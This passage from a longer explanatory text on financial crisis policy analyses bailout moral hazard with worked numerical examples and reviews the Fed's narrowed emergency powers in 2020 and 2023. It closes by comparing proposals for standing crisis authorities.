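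### An illustration: when losing a power changes behaviour

In a hypothetical example, a bank can choose between two projects. The safe one earns $4 million for certain. The risky one has a 0.8 probability of earning $10 million and a 0.2 probability of losing $30 million, so it earns 8 − 6 = $2 million on average. A bank that expects to bear its own losses chooses the safe project.

If the bank and its creditors expect the government to cover the loss with probability *q*, the average loss falls from 6 to 6(1 − *q*), and the risky project is worth 2 + 6*q*. That is more than the safe project is worth when *q* exceeds 1/3. Shareholders gain even if they receive none of the rescue money, because protected creditors lend to the bank at lower interest rates.

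| Expected chance of a rescue (*q*) | Safe project, $ million | Risky project, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |

The risky project is worth $2 million to the country as a whole in every row, because a rescue only moves the loss to taxpayers.

Suppose officials hold standing authority and everyone expects them to use it, so *q* is 1. Congress then removes the power, but bankers think there is a 0.8 chance that Congress would restore it during a crisis. The risky project's value falls from 8 to 6.8, which is still well above 4. The bank still takes the gamble, so removing the power only delays the rescue if the gamble fails. Geithner makes this argument without the arithmetic, saying that limits everyone expects to be lifted leave officials with "the worst of both worlds".

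A clawback would change the bank's choice if bankers thought the power had less than a one in three chance of being restored. It could also change the choice at higher odds if the rescue covered only part of the loss. With an 80 per cent chance of restoration, for example, the bank would no longer prefer the risky project if a rescue covered less than about 42 per cent of the loss.

Delay can also discourage risk-taking. If Congress restores the power with a probability of 0.8, but six in ten troubled firms fail before it acts, a given firm's chance of rescue is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, just under the threshold. That failure rate is plausible when a bank can fail in 36 hours and Congress needs two weeks. The crisis managers count only the harm from delay, not this deterrent effect. The deterrent is crude, though, because a run destroys the firms whose creditors leave fastest, and some of those may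 be sound.

Regulators can reach the same result without threatening to withhold help. Suppose the bank must have enough equity for its owners to bear the first $20 million of any loss, and the government is certain to cover the rest. The risky project is then worth 8 − (0.2 × 20) = $4 million to the bank, no more than the safe one. A slightly higher requirement makes the safe project the better choice even when *q* is 1. This is why Geithner wants to rely mainly on regulation to limit moral hazard. Wilmarth replies that capital rules had failed to prevent earlier crises, and that Dodd-Frank relied on many of the same agencies to enforce them.

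### What economists add to the example

In the model in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2016), the threat of bankruptcy gives managers a reason to perform well. But once a firm is failing, bankruptcy only destroys value, so a well-meaning government steps in. Firms foresee this and borrow too much. In the model, a power to wind firms up in an orderly way improves on bailouts, but the best achievable result also requires limits on borrowing and a tax on firm size. That result does not depend on the government making a promise it will later want to break.

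The example treats *q* as fixed, but in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), Farhi and Tirole let it depend on what other banks do. A government can let one bank fail but can hardly abandon all of them, and help such as lower interest rates reaches every bank at once. To adapt the example, suppose the chance of a rescue is 0.1 for a bank that fails alone and 0.8 for banks that fail together. The risky project is then worth 2.6 if the other banks play safe, which is too little for any bank to want it, but 6.8 if the others all take the same gamble and so fail at the same time. Each bank therefore has a reason to take the gamble when the others do.

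When Congress narrowed section 13(3), the Fed's emergency lending power, it banned help for a single firm but still allowed broad-based facilities. This reduced the chance of rescue mainly for a bank that fails alone, and much less for a bank that takes the same risks as many others. The law may therefore discourage unusual gambles while leaving banks attracted to the popular ones, which cause systemic crises.

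Keister (2016), in *Bailouts and Financial Fragility*, asks whether a government should ban bailouts even if it could enforce the ban. In his model, expecting a bailout leads banks to rely too much on short-term funding. But a ban can make banks hold too much cash and lend too little. It can also make runs more likely, because investors who expect no help have more reason to withdraw early. In the model, a tax on short-term debt works better than a ban.

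The illustration has so far assumed that panics cannot harm the safe project. Suppose instead that, without a backstop, a panic ruins it with probability *p*, turning a gain of $4 million into a loss of $30 million. Its expected value in millions of dollars is then 4 − 34*p*. If *p* exceeds 1/17, or about 6 per cent, that is less than the $2 million the country gets from the risky project under a backstop that prevents panics. Even a ban on rescues that everyone believes would then do more harm than good. The result depends on how often panics ruin sound firms, and Geithner and Michel disagree about that.

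Italy gave public money to a large bank despite European limits on bailouts. European law requires creditors to absorb losses of at least 8 per cent of a failing bank's liabilities before the state can help. Shortly before the rule took effect in January 2016, Italy imposed losses on some investors in four small banks. Many were ordinary savers, and one, a pensioner, killed himself. The government set up a fund to compensate these investors. In 2017 the European Commission let Italy put public money into Monte dei Paschi di Siena, a much larger bank, under an exception for solvent banks, and Italy again compensated small investors. The Group of Thirty cites the episode as evidence that politicians may find the consequences of imposing losses unacceptable.

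### A Fed chairman who would not promise

Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chairman in May 2026, had worked on the 2008 rescues. In a March 2026 letter to him, Warren wrote that he had a "central role" in arranging them and an ethics waiver that let him deal directly with Morgan Stanley (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She later asked him in writing whether his actions had made the too-big-to-fail problem worse. He replied in one sentence that he favoured reforms to improve competition among banks (*Questions for The Honorable Kevin Warsh*).

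At a House hearing on July 14, 2026, Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, pressed Warsh about stablecoins, a market of about $310 billion. Sherman compared them to money market funds and asked whether the Fed would rescue them as it had helped the funds in 2008. Warsh said he still had scars from that crisis and that "we do not want to be in the bailout business full stop". Asked again, he said the Fed wanted to be in a position where it was not bailing out anybody. Sherman told him he was not really answering the question, as *Warsh Twice Declines To Rule Out Fed Support if Stablecoins Face a Run* (2026) reports.

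Trade reporters interpreted Warsh's remarks differently. Bitcoin Magazine's *Fed Chair Warsh* has "No Bailout for Crypto Industry in Crisis" in its headline, but the article acknowledges that Warsh gave no absolute pledge and spoke of acting to limit "extraordinary" risks.

A firm promise would have had little value anyway. Warsh's July statements would not prevent a broad-based facility for stablecoin issuers that met the conditions of section 13(3). He or a successor would make that decision during a run, when refusing would look much more harmful than it did at the hearing.

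Geithner would see some merit in the vagueness. He wanted officials to keep investors unsure how quickly and how far they would help, so that investors would stay nervous "up to the edge of the abyss". In the illustration, uncertainty restrains the bank only if it lowers the expected chance of a rescue below one in three. An issuer who hears a chairman twice decline to rule out help may well expect a higher chance than that.

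### What bond prices can and cannot tell

Because economists cannot observe whether bankers expect a rescue, they look at what creditors charge banks. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025), Berndt, Duffie and Zhu study the largest American banks before and after Lehman's bankruptcy. They estimate how close each bank was to insolvency and compare that with the price of insuring its debt against default. If creditors demand more for the same risk of insolvency, they presumably think a rescue is less likely. The paper finds that the expected chance of a bailout fell substantially after Lehman's bankruptcy. An earlier draft estimated that the banks' borrowing costs, for a given risk of insolvency, rose by 50 to 100 per cent.

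This is evidence that something changed after 2008, but it has limits. Suppose a bank has a 2 per cent chance of serious trouble each year, and its bondholders would lose 60 cents on the dollar without a rescue. If they expect a rescue with probability *q*, they need 2% × 0.6 × (1 − *q*) in additional interest, ignoring any extra reward for bearing risk.

| Expected chance of a rescue, before → after | Extra interest, before → after |
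|---|---|
| 80% → 60% | 0.24% → 0.48% |
| 50% → 0% | 0.60% → 1.20% |

The extra interest doubles in both rows. With a 60 per cent chance of rescue, the risky project in the earlier illustration is still worth $5.6 million and the bank still gambles, but with no chance of rescue it stops. A large rise in borrowing costs therefore doesn't show whether discipline has been restored. To find out, an economist also needs to know the level of *q*, which depends on assumptions about how much creditors would lose.

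The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the clawback from the effects of other changes. Lehman's creditors lost heavily in September 2008, almost two years before Dodd-Frank, and those losses alone may have led investors to expect fewer rescues. Over the following decade, regulators raised capital requirements, the FDIC acquired orderly liquidation authority, and the largest banks issued bonds designed to absorb losses. Creditors who expect the FDIC to impose losses on them under that authority will charge higher interest, regardless of the Fed's lending powers.

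Comparing countries might show whether limiting emergency powers made creditors expect fewer rescues, because Britain and Japan kept most of the powers that the United States gave up. If expectations of rescue fell about as much in those countries as in the United States, then capital rules and new ways of closing banks would explain most of the decline, and Congress would have added little market discipline by weakening the Fed, the FDIC and the Treasury.

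## How the narrowed powers performed in 2020 and 2023

Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson published *Firefighting* in April 2019, warning that officials would face the next panic with too few powers. Eleven months later, the coronavirus pandemic caused a panic. Another began in March 2023, when depositors rushed to withdraw their money from Silicon Valley Bank. Both times, officials had to work within the limits Congress had set after 2008.

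### What the Fed did before Congress acted

When the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on March 11, 2020, investors were already selling whatever they could to raise cash, including US government bonds, which people usually buy in a crisis. Jeremy Stein, a former Fed governor, recalled at the Atlanta Fed's *2026 Financial Markets Conference* (2026) that bond funds, foreign central banks and hedge funds sold roughly $1 trillion of these bonds in a very short time.

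The Fed used its everyday powers for its largest responses. It bought about $1.6 trillion of bonds by the end of May, according to Stein. On March 15 it cut the interest rate at the discount window, its ordinary lending programme for banks, and offered loans there for up to 90 days. It also made short-term loans to securities dealers and supplied dollars to foreign central banks, a power Geithner listed as necessary. The Congressional Research Service's *The Size of Federal Reserve COVID-19* (2021) puts the peaks at $496 billion for the dealer loans and nearly $450 billion for the dollars sent abroad. Each peak was higher than the peak of all emergency lending under section 13(3).

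The Fed also created nine emergency facilities under section 13(3). The table combines the two that bought company bonds. The amounts come from Labonte (2021), *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19*, and show peak or final lending up to early 2021.

| Facility | What it financed | Announced (2020) | Opened | Treasury money pledged, $ billion | Amount lent, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
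| Primary Dealer | Large securities dealers | March 17 | March 20 | 0 | 33.4 |
| Commercial Paper | Companies' short-term debt | March 17 | April 14 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Money Market | Assets sold by money market funds | March 18 | March 23 | 10 | 53.2 |
| Corporate Credit (two) | Company bonds | March 23 | May 12 | 75 | 14.1 |
| Asset-Backed Securities | Bundles of consumer and business loans | March 23 | June 17 | 10 | 4.1 |
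| Paycheck Protection | Government-guaranteed loans to small firms | April 6 | April 16 | 0 | 70.8 |
| Municipal | State and city debt | April 9 | May 26 | 35 | 6.4 |
| Main Street | Loans to mid-sized firms and nonprofits | April 9 | July 6 | 75 | 16.5 |

The Congressional Research Service reports that this lending peaked at $197 billion on April 15, all of it from the first three facilities. That figure looks too high, because the individual peaks of those three add up to only about $91 billion.

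Since 2010 the Fed has needed the Treasury secretary's approval for each facility. This caused no visible delay in March 2020, because Secretary Steven Mnuchin had approved each one by the time the Fed published its terms. The requirement that a facility be open to a whole class of borrowers was no obstacle either, since the Fed wanted to support whole markets.

In 2020, the Fed used the money market facility to work around the ban on guaranteeing money market funds. A fund that needed cash could sell assets to a bank, which borrowed the purchase price from the Fed and pledged the assets as collateral. If the assets lost value, the bank could surrender them and owe nothing more, so it had no reason to refuse the purchase. The facility made 568 loans in its first week, which helped 102 funds meet withdrawals. It made no new loans after April 23.

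The stricter collateral rule had more effect. In 2008 the Fed relied on a pool of issuers' fees to cover unsecured commercial paper, but in 2020 it used $10 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non-Bank Emergency Lending* (2021) calls the legality of this "not straightforward", because the fund's stated purpose was to stabilise exchange rates. So officials were again stretching the same 1934 statute, this time to meet a condition Congress had added to prevent losses.

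By March 23 the Treasury had pledged $50 billion from the fund: $10 billion each for commercial paper and money market funds, and $30 billion for corporate bonds and asset-backed securities. The fund held about $94 billion, much of it in foreign currency and reserve assets issued by the International Monetary Fund. Existing law had let the Fed support most of the troubled markets, but the money to absorb losses was running short.

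### What the CARES Act added

President Trump signed the CARES Act on March 27, 2020, sixteen days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The act put $500 billion into the Exchange Stabilization Fund, at least $454 billion of it to back Fed lending.

The Treasury pledged $75 billion to the two company bond facilities, which could together buy up to $750 billion. It would therefore bear the first $75 billion of any losses, equal to 10 per cent of the maximum purchases. At that ratio, $454 billion of backing could have supported about $4.5 trillion of lending.

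The act also temporarily restored two powers whose loss the crisis managers had regretted. Until the end of 2020, the Treasury could again guarantee money market funds, and the FDIC could guarantee bank debt without another vote by Congress. Officials used neither power, but this is weak evidence that the guarantees were unnecessary, because knowing from March 27 that they were available may have reassured investors. However, the first facilities were already lending by then and had eased the run on money market funds without a guarantee.

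The facilities backed by the new money lent very little. Readers can compare the announced limits listed by the Congressional Research Service with Labonte's lending figures.

| Facility | Announced limit, $ billion | Lent, $ billion | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Credit (two) | 750 | 14.1 | 1.9% |
| Asset-Backed Securities | 100 | 4.1 | 4.1% |
| Main Street | 600 | 16.5 | 2.8% |
| Municipal | 500 | 6.4 | 1.3% |
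| Total | 1,950 | 41.1 | 2.1% |

The Treasury had pledged $195 billion to these facilities, enough to fund all their loans itself almost five times over. Of the two bond facilities, the one meant to buy new debt directly from companies never bought any. The municipal facility lent only to the state of Illinois and New York's transit authority.

Labonte offers two explanations, that markets recovered soon after the announcements and that the Fed's terms were then less attractive than private credit. Borrowers had better offers only because markets had recovered.

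Main Street's low use is harder to count as a success. It was meant for firms that had lost income but could survive, and it let them put off interest for a year and principal for two, but it made only about 1,800 loans, 15 of them to nonprofits. Mid-sized firms depend on banks, which were tightening their lending standards, while large companies can sell bonds once investors calm down. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, said in May 2020 that the Fed had "lending powers, not spending powers". It had to lend on terms that made repayment likely, and many of these firms needed grants.

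### How a small purchase moved a large market

The Fed's corporate bond facilities affected prices before they bought anything. One researcher who studied them, writing for the Simon Business School, compares about $15 billion of purchases with a rise of about $1 trillion in market valuations. Investors may have responded to the purchases they expected, or to a belief that the Fed would buy far more if conditions got worse.

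Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2025), in *Whatever It Takes?*, used option prices to separate these explanations. An option to sell a bond at a fixed price is a form of insurance, and its cost depends on how far investors think the bond's price might fall. Options at different fixed prices therefore show what investors expect in good, middling and terrible outcomes. An economist can compare option prices before and after an announcement to estimate how much support investors expect in each outcome.

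Suppose investors think there is a one-in-four chance of a crash, and that a bond will be worth $70 in a crash and $90 otherwise. After the Fed's announcement, they expect it to be worth $80 in a crash and $92 otherwise.

| Outcome | Chance | Before | After | Expected support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3/4 | $90 | $92 | $2 |
| Crash | 1/4 | $70 | $80 | $10 |
| Average | | $85 | $89 | $4 |

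The expected support is five times as large in the crash as in the other outcome. If the Fed had offered $2 in both outcomes, the average would have risen by only $2, so the extra help in a crash accounts for half of the total rise.

These invented numbers match the study's main results. For the March 2020 announcement, Haddad and colleagues found that investors expected five times the median scenario's price support if conditions worsened. In a 2022 draft, they attributed half of the market's response to this implied promise.

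The method works only if the announcement changed how corporate bonds would perform in each outcome but not how likely each outcome was. That may not hold for March 23, because the Fed also promised in the same statement to buy as many government bonds as it needed to, and Congress was close to agreeing on the CARES Act. Either could have made a crash seem less likely. The result is still hard to explain by corporate bond purchases alone, given how few the Fed eventually made.

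The facilities therefore cost little, partly because investors believed the Fed was committed to much more support than it ever had to provide. The study also finds that such beliefs affect how markets respond to later announcements, as investors come to expect the same help next time. A drafter who judges an emergency power by the money spent will miss this drawback.

### The second clawback

On November 19, 2020, Mnuchin asked the Fed to return its unused CARES Act money and refused to extend the facilities that money backed beyond December 31. He agreed to a 90-day extension of the other four. The Fed said publicly that it would rather keep them all because the economy was still vulnerable, but it agreed to return the money. In January 2021 the Treasury and the Fed cut the backing for all facilities to $52.8 billion.

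Congress made most of this permanent on December 27. The new law left Section 13(3) unchanged but barred the Fed from reopening the CARES Act facilities for company bonds, municipal debt and mid-sized firms. It also stopped the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to back programmes "the same as" those. Senator Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, had wanted to ban similar programmes too.

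This clawback came nine months after the powers were granted, whereas Dodd-Frank came almost two years after the panic of September 2008. Pandemic deaths were still rising, but company bond sales had reached a record for the year, so those who wanted to end the programmes could argue that the financial emergency was over. Supporters could reply that markets were calm because the facilities existed. Markets stayed calm after the facilities closed, which favours the first view, though vaccines had begun to arrive in the same weeks and may also have helped.

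The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation argues that a Treasury secretary who can veto a facility can in practice dictate its design, terms and duration. The secretary approved facilities within days in March 2020, but in November, after President Trump had lost the election, the same secretary used this power to close facilities that the incoming administration might have wanted.

### From Silicon Valley Bank's closure to a Sunday guarantee

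Silicon Valley Bank had grown quickly by taking deposits from technology firms. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) reports that the bank's assets rose by 198 per cent between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33 per cent at similar banks, and that 80 per cent of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit at the end of 2021. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose.

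| Eastern time, March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8, evening | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it has sold and says it will raise capital |
| Thursday 9 | Customers withdraw $42 billion |
| Friday 10, late morning | California closes the bank; the FDIC takes over and promises access to insured deposits by Monday |
| Friday 10, afternoon and evening | Signature Bank in New York loses about a fifth of its deposits within hours |
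| Saturday 11 | Staff at the FDIC, the Fed and the Treasury assess the danger to other banks |
| Sunday 12, daytime | New York closes Signature; the FDIC's and the Fed's boards recommend the systemic risk exception for both banks, and the Treasury secretary invokes it |
| Sunday 12, 6.15 p.m. | The agencies announce that all depositors at both banks are safe, and the Fed announces a new lending programme |
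| Monday 13, morning | Depositors can withdraw all their money |

The rules that Congress tightened in 2010 did not prevent a weekend rescue in 2023. The agencies announced it about 55 hours after the first bank closed. By then they had completed the required votes and consultations, and the Treasury had approved a section 13(3) facility.

The narrowed powers did affect the form of the government's response in 2023. Officials could protect the depositors of two failed banks, but without a vote of Congress they couldn't promise the same to depositors at banks that were still open. First Republic, a California bank with many large deposits, continued to lose them. Eleven big banks deposited $30 billion there on March 16 to show confidence, but First Republic failed on May 1, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase without using the systemic risk exception.

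GAO found that withdrawals from all but the 25 largest banks slowed in the week after the announcement and stabilised in the next. It concluded that the intervention probably helped, but that nobody can know what would have happened without it. The new lending programme began at the same time, which also makes it impossible to separate the effects of the two measures in the figures.

The FDIC estimates that using the exception cost it $16.7 billion that uninsured depositors would otherwise have lost, according to the Congressional Research Service. It recovers the money through a special charge on banks. The main criticism is moral hazard. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature were only the 16th and 29th largest banks in the country, so customers of any bank that size may now expect full protection and stop checking whether their bank is sound. Congress has not narrowed the exception in response,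 but a later law requires the regulator of a failed bank to report on its own supervision and gives GAO more to review.

### Lending against bonds at their face value

The Fed's new facility, the Bank Term Funding Program, addressed a wider problem. American banks had more than $600 billion of unrealised losses on bonds, and a bank that sold bonds to repay depositors would have to recognise the losses on them.

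Banks could borrow for up to a year against government bonds and similar securities. The Fed valued the securities at par, the amount they would repay at maturity, rather than at their lower market price. The Treasury pledged $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to cover losses. The December 2020 law did not prevent the programme, because it was not the same as any the law had banned.

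Suppose the imaginary bank from earlier sections had put its $90 million into government bonds that are now worth 80 cents on the dollar. It still has $10 million in cash and owes depositors $92 million. At market prices its assets are worth $82 million, $10 million less than it owes. An ordinary secured loan could raise at most $72 million, leaving the last depositors unpaid. The new facility would lend $90 million, enough to pay everyone and leave $8 million in cash.

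If the bank then failed, the Fed would have bonds worth $72 million and a claim on the remaining $8 million, against a loan of $90 million. The Fed and the Treasury would bear the $10 million loss instead of the depositors. If the bank survived until its bonds matured and could pay the interest on the loan until then, nobody would lose anything.

The facility therefore came close to providing capital rather than loans. Supporters could argue that government bonds are certain to repay their face value. Critics could answer that a one-year loan may fall due long before the bonds do, and that a bank with losses on this scale is insolvent by any market measure. The narrow legal definition of insolvency did not exclude such a bank from borrowing.

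The interest rate caused a separate problem. The Fed charged a tenth of a percentage point more than investors' forecast of overnight interest rates for the coming year. This small penalty disappeared when investors began to expect rate cuts. By January 2024 a bank could borrow at about 4.9 per cent and earn 5.4 per cent by leaving the money on deposit at the Fed, a profit of about $5 million a year on a $1 billion loan.

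GAO recorded about $74 billion of loans on April 19, 2023, a month after the run. Lending peaked at about $168 billion in late January 2024, long after the panic had ended. The rate on new loans rose and fell with market forecasts, which had allowed banks to profit from borrowing and turned an emergency programme into a subsidy. The Fed then raised the rate enough to remove that profit, and it stopped lending on March 11, 2024, as scheduled. Banks had repaid every loan a year later, and the episode cost taxpayers little.

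### Why the bank could not borrow in time

Silicon Valley Bank could legally have borrowed from the Fed on any day before it failed. It had difficulty doing so because borrowing at the discount window takes preparation:

1. The bank signs the Fed's lending agreements.
2. It pledges collateral and transfers any securities to an account the Fed controls.
3. The Fed checks that no other lender has a claim on the collateral and decides how much it will lend against it.
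4. The bank requests the loan and receives the cash.

Once the first three steps are complete, the fourth can take minutes. The Fed's review, published in April 2023, found that Silicon Valley Bank had pledged little collateral and had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow. During the run, it could not quickly move securities from the bank that held them for safekeeping or from the Federal Home Loan Bank to which it had pledged many of its assets.

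Signature had similar trouble on Friday, March 10. FDIC Chairman Martin Gruenberg testified that its managers could not say accurately how much cash it needed. The bank, its regulators and the Federal Home Loan Bank of New York arranged the collateral for a discount window loan minutes before the Fed's payment system closed.

Better preparation might have kept Silicon Valley Bank open until the weekend, giving buyers and officials more time, but it might not have saved the bank. Customers withdrew or tried to withdraw $142 billion in two days, about four-fifths of the $175 billion in deposits it had held at the end of 2022, and the bank's bonds were worth much less than it had paid for them.

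Banks responded by pledging more collateral at the discount window. Fed governor Michael Barr said in May 2026 that the increase exceeded $1 trillion (Barr, *Efficient and Effective Central Banking*). He also warned that readiness tends to fade with the memory of a crisis.

### Changes to the discount window in 2026

The Fed has made borrowing faster. *Fed's discount window supports market liquidity, Jefferson says* (Saphir, 2026) reported in September that a self-service online portal handled 60 per cent of discount window loans, replacing phone calls to the regional Reserve Banks. Banks can also pledge government bonds late in the day and borrow against them the same day. *Fed's Jefferson* (Campbell, 2026) adds that the Fed is working on coordination with the Federal Home Loan Banks, which should help a bank whose collateral is in the wrong place.

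Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wants more far-reaching reform. In March 2026 she pointed out that each of the 12 Reserve Banks has its own procedures and may treat similar borrowers differently, as American Banker's *Fed's Bowman sets her sights on discount window reform* reports. She also said that banks still avoid the discount window because borrowing from it carries a stigma.

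The most disputed proposal concerns the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Suppose the imaginary bank must cover $20 million in withdrawals and has $10 million in cash. Under the present rule, it would have to hold another $10 million in assets such as government bonds. If regulators counted what the Fed would lend against pledged business loans, the bank could meet the rule without buying any bonds.

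Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports counting banks' capacity to borrow from the discount window toward their liquidity requirements, up to a cap. He argues that banks now use up everything else before they go to the window, so borrowing from it does signal trouble. The FDIC has floated a similar idea. Ni (2026), in *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*, reports that FDIC chairman Travis Hill said Silicon Valley Bank showed that banks cannot always sell securities fast enough, but acknowledged that the stigma of borrowing was an unsolved problem. Bautzer (2026), in *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window*, reported in October that regulators were close to proposing a change.

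Barr objects that the proposal simply reduces the protection big banks must provide for themselves. Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, also called it "unwise" (Koroes, 2026, *Former Richmond Fed chief to oppose discount window reform*).

Counting pledged collateral toward liquidity requirements would reward the preparation that Silicon Valley Bank neglected. But it would also let banks hold fewer liquid assets by relying on discount window loans, which they will hesitate to request if the stigma persists. Regulators could avoid this trade-off by requiring banks to pledge collateral and test the window without reducing the other requirements. The Fed's supervisors seem to have moved away from that approach. *Fed fractures post-SVB consensus on emergency liquidity* (Kirkel and Xiao, 2026) reported in January that new supervisory principles favoured borrowing from the Federal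 Home Loan Banks over preparing to use the discount window.

### The failure that neither crisis produced

Neither episode tested the biggest change of 2010, the end of Fed loans to a single firm. No large nonbank financial firm came close to failing in 2020 as Bear Stearns and AIG did in 2008, and the firms that failed in 2023 were banks. The events of 2020 did confirm that the Fed can still open broad facilities, as Long had expected in *Revised Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act* before the pandemic.

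Large non-bank firms may have survived in 2020 because they had less short-term debt than in 2008, or because the Fed quickly supported the markets they relied on. If lower debt explains their survival, the country has less need for single-firm loans. If the Fed's support explains it, the country may still need those loans when one firm fails in otherwise calm markets, since the Fed would have little reason to open a broad facility. Officials could use orderly liquidation instead, but they have not yet tried it.

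Congress allowed the Treasury to help individual companies outside finance. The CARES Act set aside up to $46 billion for loans to airlines and businesses critical to national security, which Scott and Labonte describe as a separate part of the package. In July 2020 the Treasury used this power to lend $700 million to one trucking company, YRC Worldwide, and took about 30 per cent of its shares. Congress will sometimes grant such a power during a crisis, but the YRC loan came more than three months after the act, and an investment bank losing its funding would need help within days.

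### Days from shock to usable power

The counts in the table start from Lehman's bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, the declaration of a pandemic on March 11, 2020, and the run on Silicon Valley Bank on March 9, 2023. For existing powers, the third column gives the day officials approved or announced the measure, and for new powers, it gives the day the law took effect.

| Measure | Source of the power | Days until available | Days until first used |
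|---|---|---|---|
| **2008** | | | |
| AIG credit line | Existing | 1 | 1 |
| Money market fund guarantee | Existing, stretched | 4 | 14 |
| TARP | New law | 18 | 43 |
| **2020** | | | |
| Primary Dealer facility | Existing | 6 | 9 |
| Money Market facility | Existing | 7 | 12 |
| Commercial Paper facility | Existing | 6 | 34 |
| CARES Act backing for Fed lending | New law | 16 | 62 |
| **2023** | | | |
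| Systemic risk exception | Existing | 3 | 4 |
| Bank Term Funding Program | Existing | 3 | 6 or fewer |

The existing powers were available within a week in the crises of 2008, 2020 and 2023. New laws took 18 days in 2008 and still took 16 in 2020, even though the Senate passed the CARES Act with no votes against it.

The delays in the last column depended more on preparation than on law. The dealer facility opened three days after its announcement because the Fed already did business with those dealers every day. The commercial paper facility had the same legal basis and a model from 2008, but it took four weeks to open because the Fed had to set up a company to buy the paper. The first purchases backed by the CARES Act, on May 12, came after their announcement alone had moved bond prices.

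The starting date for each crisis is a matter of judgement. Markets began to fall in late February 2020, and Silicon Valley Bank's losses on its bonds had appeared in its accounts for months. An earlier date would add the same number of days to every figure for that crisis, so the gap between existing and new powers would still be 17 days in 2008, measured from the AIG loan to TARP, and 10 days in 2020.

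## Writing a standing power: the trigger, the decision-makers, the scope and the money

Officials can use a standing power quickly, but that helps little if the power does not fit the crisis. Its drafters must decide in advance what officials have to find before they use it (the trigger), who must agree, what help officials may give and to which firms, and where the money comes from.

Writing the law in calm times can avoid public alarm as well as delay. Gordon and Muller (2010), in *Avoiding Eight-Alarm Fires in the Political Economy of Systemic Risk Management*, argue that a government seeking powers during a panic has to frighten legislators into acting, and that this frightens the public too. They cite the VIX, which measures how far investors expect share prices to swing. It closed at about 31 on the day Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, rose to 36 as officials pleaded with Congress, reached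 48 when the House rejected the rescue bill and peaked at 80 in November 2008. Some economists objected that the officials' speeches had caused the alarm. Gordon and Muller reply that the need was urgent and only Congress could provide the money. Both views support enacting the power beforehand, since officials who already have it need not make such speeches.

### Four proposals

*Confronting Financial Crisis* (Gordon and Muller, 2012) proposes a Systemic Emergency Insurance Fund. The Treasury would run it and could use up to $1 trillion, about 7 per cent of American annual output at the time. That limit would grow in line with total credit market debt. The Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC would all have to agree before the fund was used. It could buy shares in financial firms, support the FDIC's takeover of a failing firm, or absorb losses on emergency Fed lending. Large financial firms, including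 hedge funds and money market funds, would pay in $250 billion over 20 years, with riskier firms paying more. The Treasury would borrow anything beyond that, and the same firms would cover its losses.

*Guarantor of Last Resort* (Judge, 2019) proposes an Emergency Guarantee Authority. After consulting the president, the Treasury secretary could guarantee whatever debts were at the centre of a panic, at banks or elsewhere. The secretary would choose the terms. Firms might opt in and pay a fee, or the guarantee might cover a whole class of creditors automatically. It could cover all or part of a debt, and a cap could keep the total near the amount outstanding when the panic began. The guarantees would expire within two years, by which time officials would need a plan for the underlying losses.

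Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, would give officials more powers, including to make unsecured loans and buy shares, according to Vanderbilt law professor Morgan Ricks's survey of such plans in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Guarantor of Last Resort*. His reasons include an argument he made with Anthony Casey in a 2015 article, quoted by Judge, that Congress cannot foresee emergencies well enough to write an insurance scheme that charges each firm in advance. Judge also lists Posner among the scholars who think officials broke the law in 2008. In *The Executive Unbound*, Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue more generally that legislatures and courts act too late to control a government in an emergency, and that elections and public opinion restrain it more than statutes do.

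If that is right, narrow powers push officials to stretch the law rather than preventing rescues. The events of 2008 only partly support this, since Wallach found that clear prohibitions still constrained officials.

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research body with members from finance, business, law and universities, focuses its plan on lending to nonbanks. The Treasury would decide whether a proposed programme carried "significant credit risk", meaning a substantial likelihood that borrowers could not repay. If it did, the Treasury would design the programme and take responsibility for it, and the Fed would carry it out as the Treasury's agent. Otherwise, the Fed could lend on its own terms without the Treasury's approval. Loans to companies outside finance would always count as carrying significant credit risk.

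### The trigger: an open standard or a number

The Fed has loosely interpreted the phrase "unusual and exigent circumstances" in section 13(3), which is undefined. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation recounts that in 1966 the Fed authorised emergency loans to institutions outside the Federal Reserve System because some of them might face unusual withdrawals. The Fed did so again in 1969, though nobody expected the financial system to collapse on either occasion.

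An open standard can cover events its drafters never imagined, but it leaves restraint to the people who use it, and they may act too readily or too cautiously. Gordon and Muller worry more about caution. They say the Fed feared that declaring an emergency would create one. In the 1987 stock market crash, it supported securities firms only indirectly, by lending to banks that then lent to the firms.

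With a measurable threshold, investors and judges would know exactly when the power was available. None of the four plans uses one, perhaps because a workable level is hard to choose. If the law had required the VIX to close above 40, officials could not have used the power on the day of the AIG loan or for most of the following two weeks. A lower threshold would let them act whenever markets were merely nervous. Creditors could also bet on a published number, staying with a weak firm if they expected a rescue and fleeing if the index stalled just below the threshold.

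The plans instead require officials to make a finding, and they differ in how severe conditions must be. Gordon and Muller set a strict test, under which the agencies must find that the financial system is in distress, that ordinary powers cannot deal with the distress and that it threatens to disrupt the economy severely. Judge's test is that the stability of the financial system is under threat, acting would bring benefits and there is no private alternative. The Committee would let the Treasury act earlier, once disruption in lending markets severely impaired access to credit for borrowers in general or across a broad sector.

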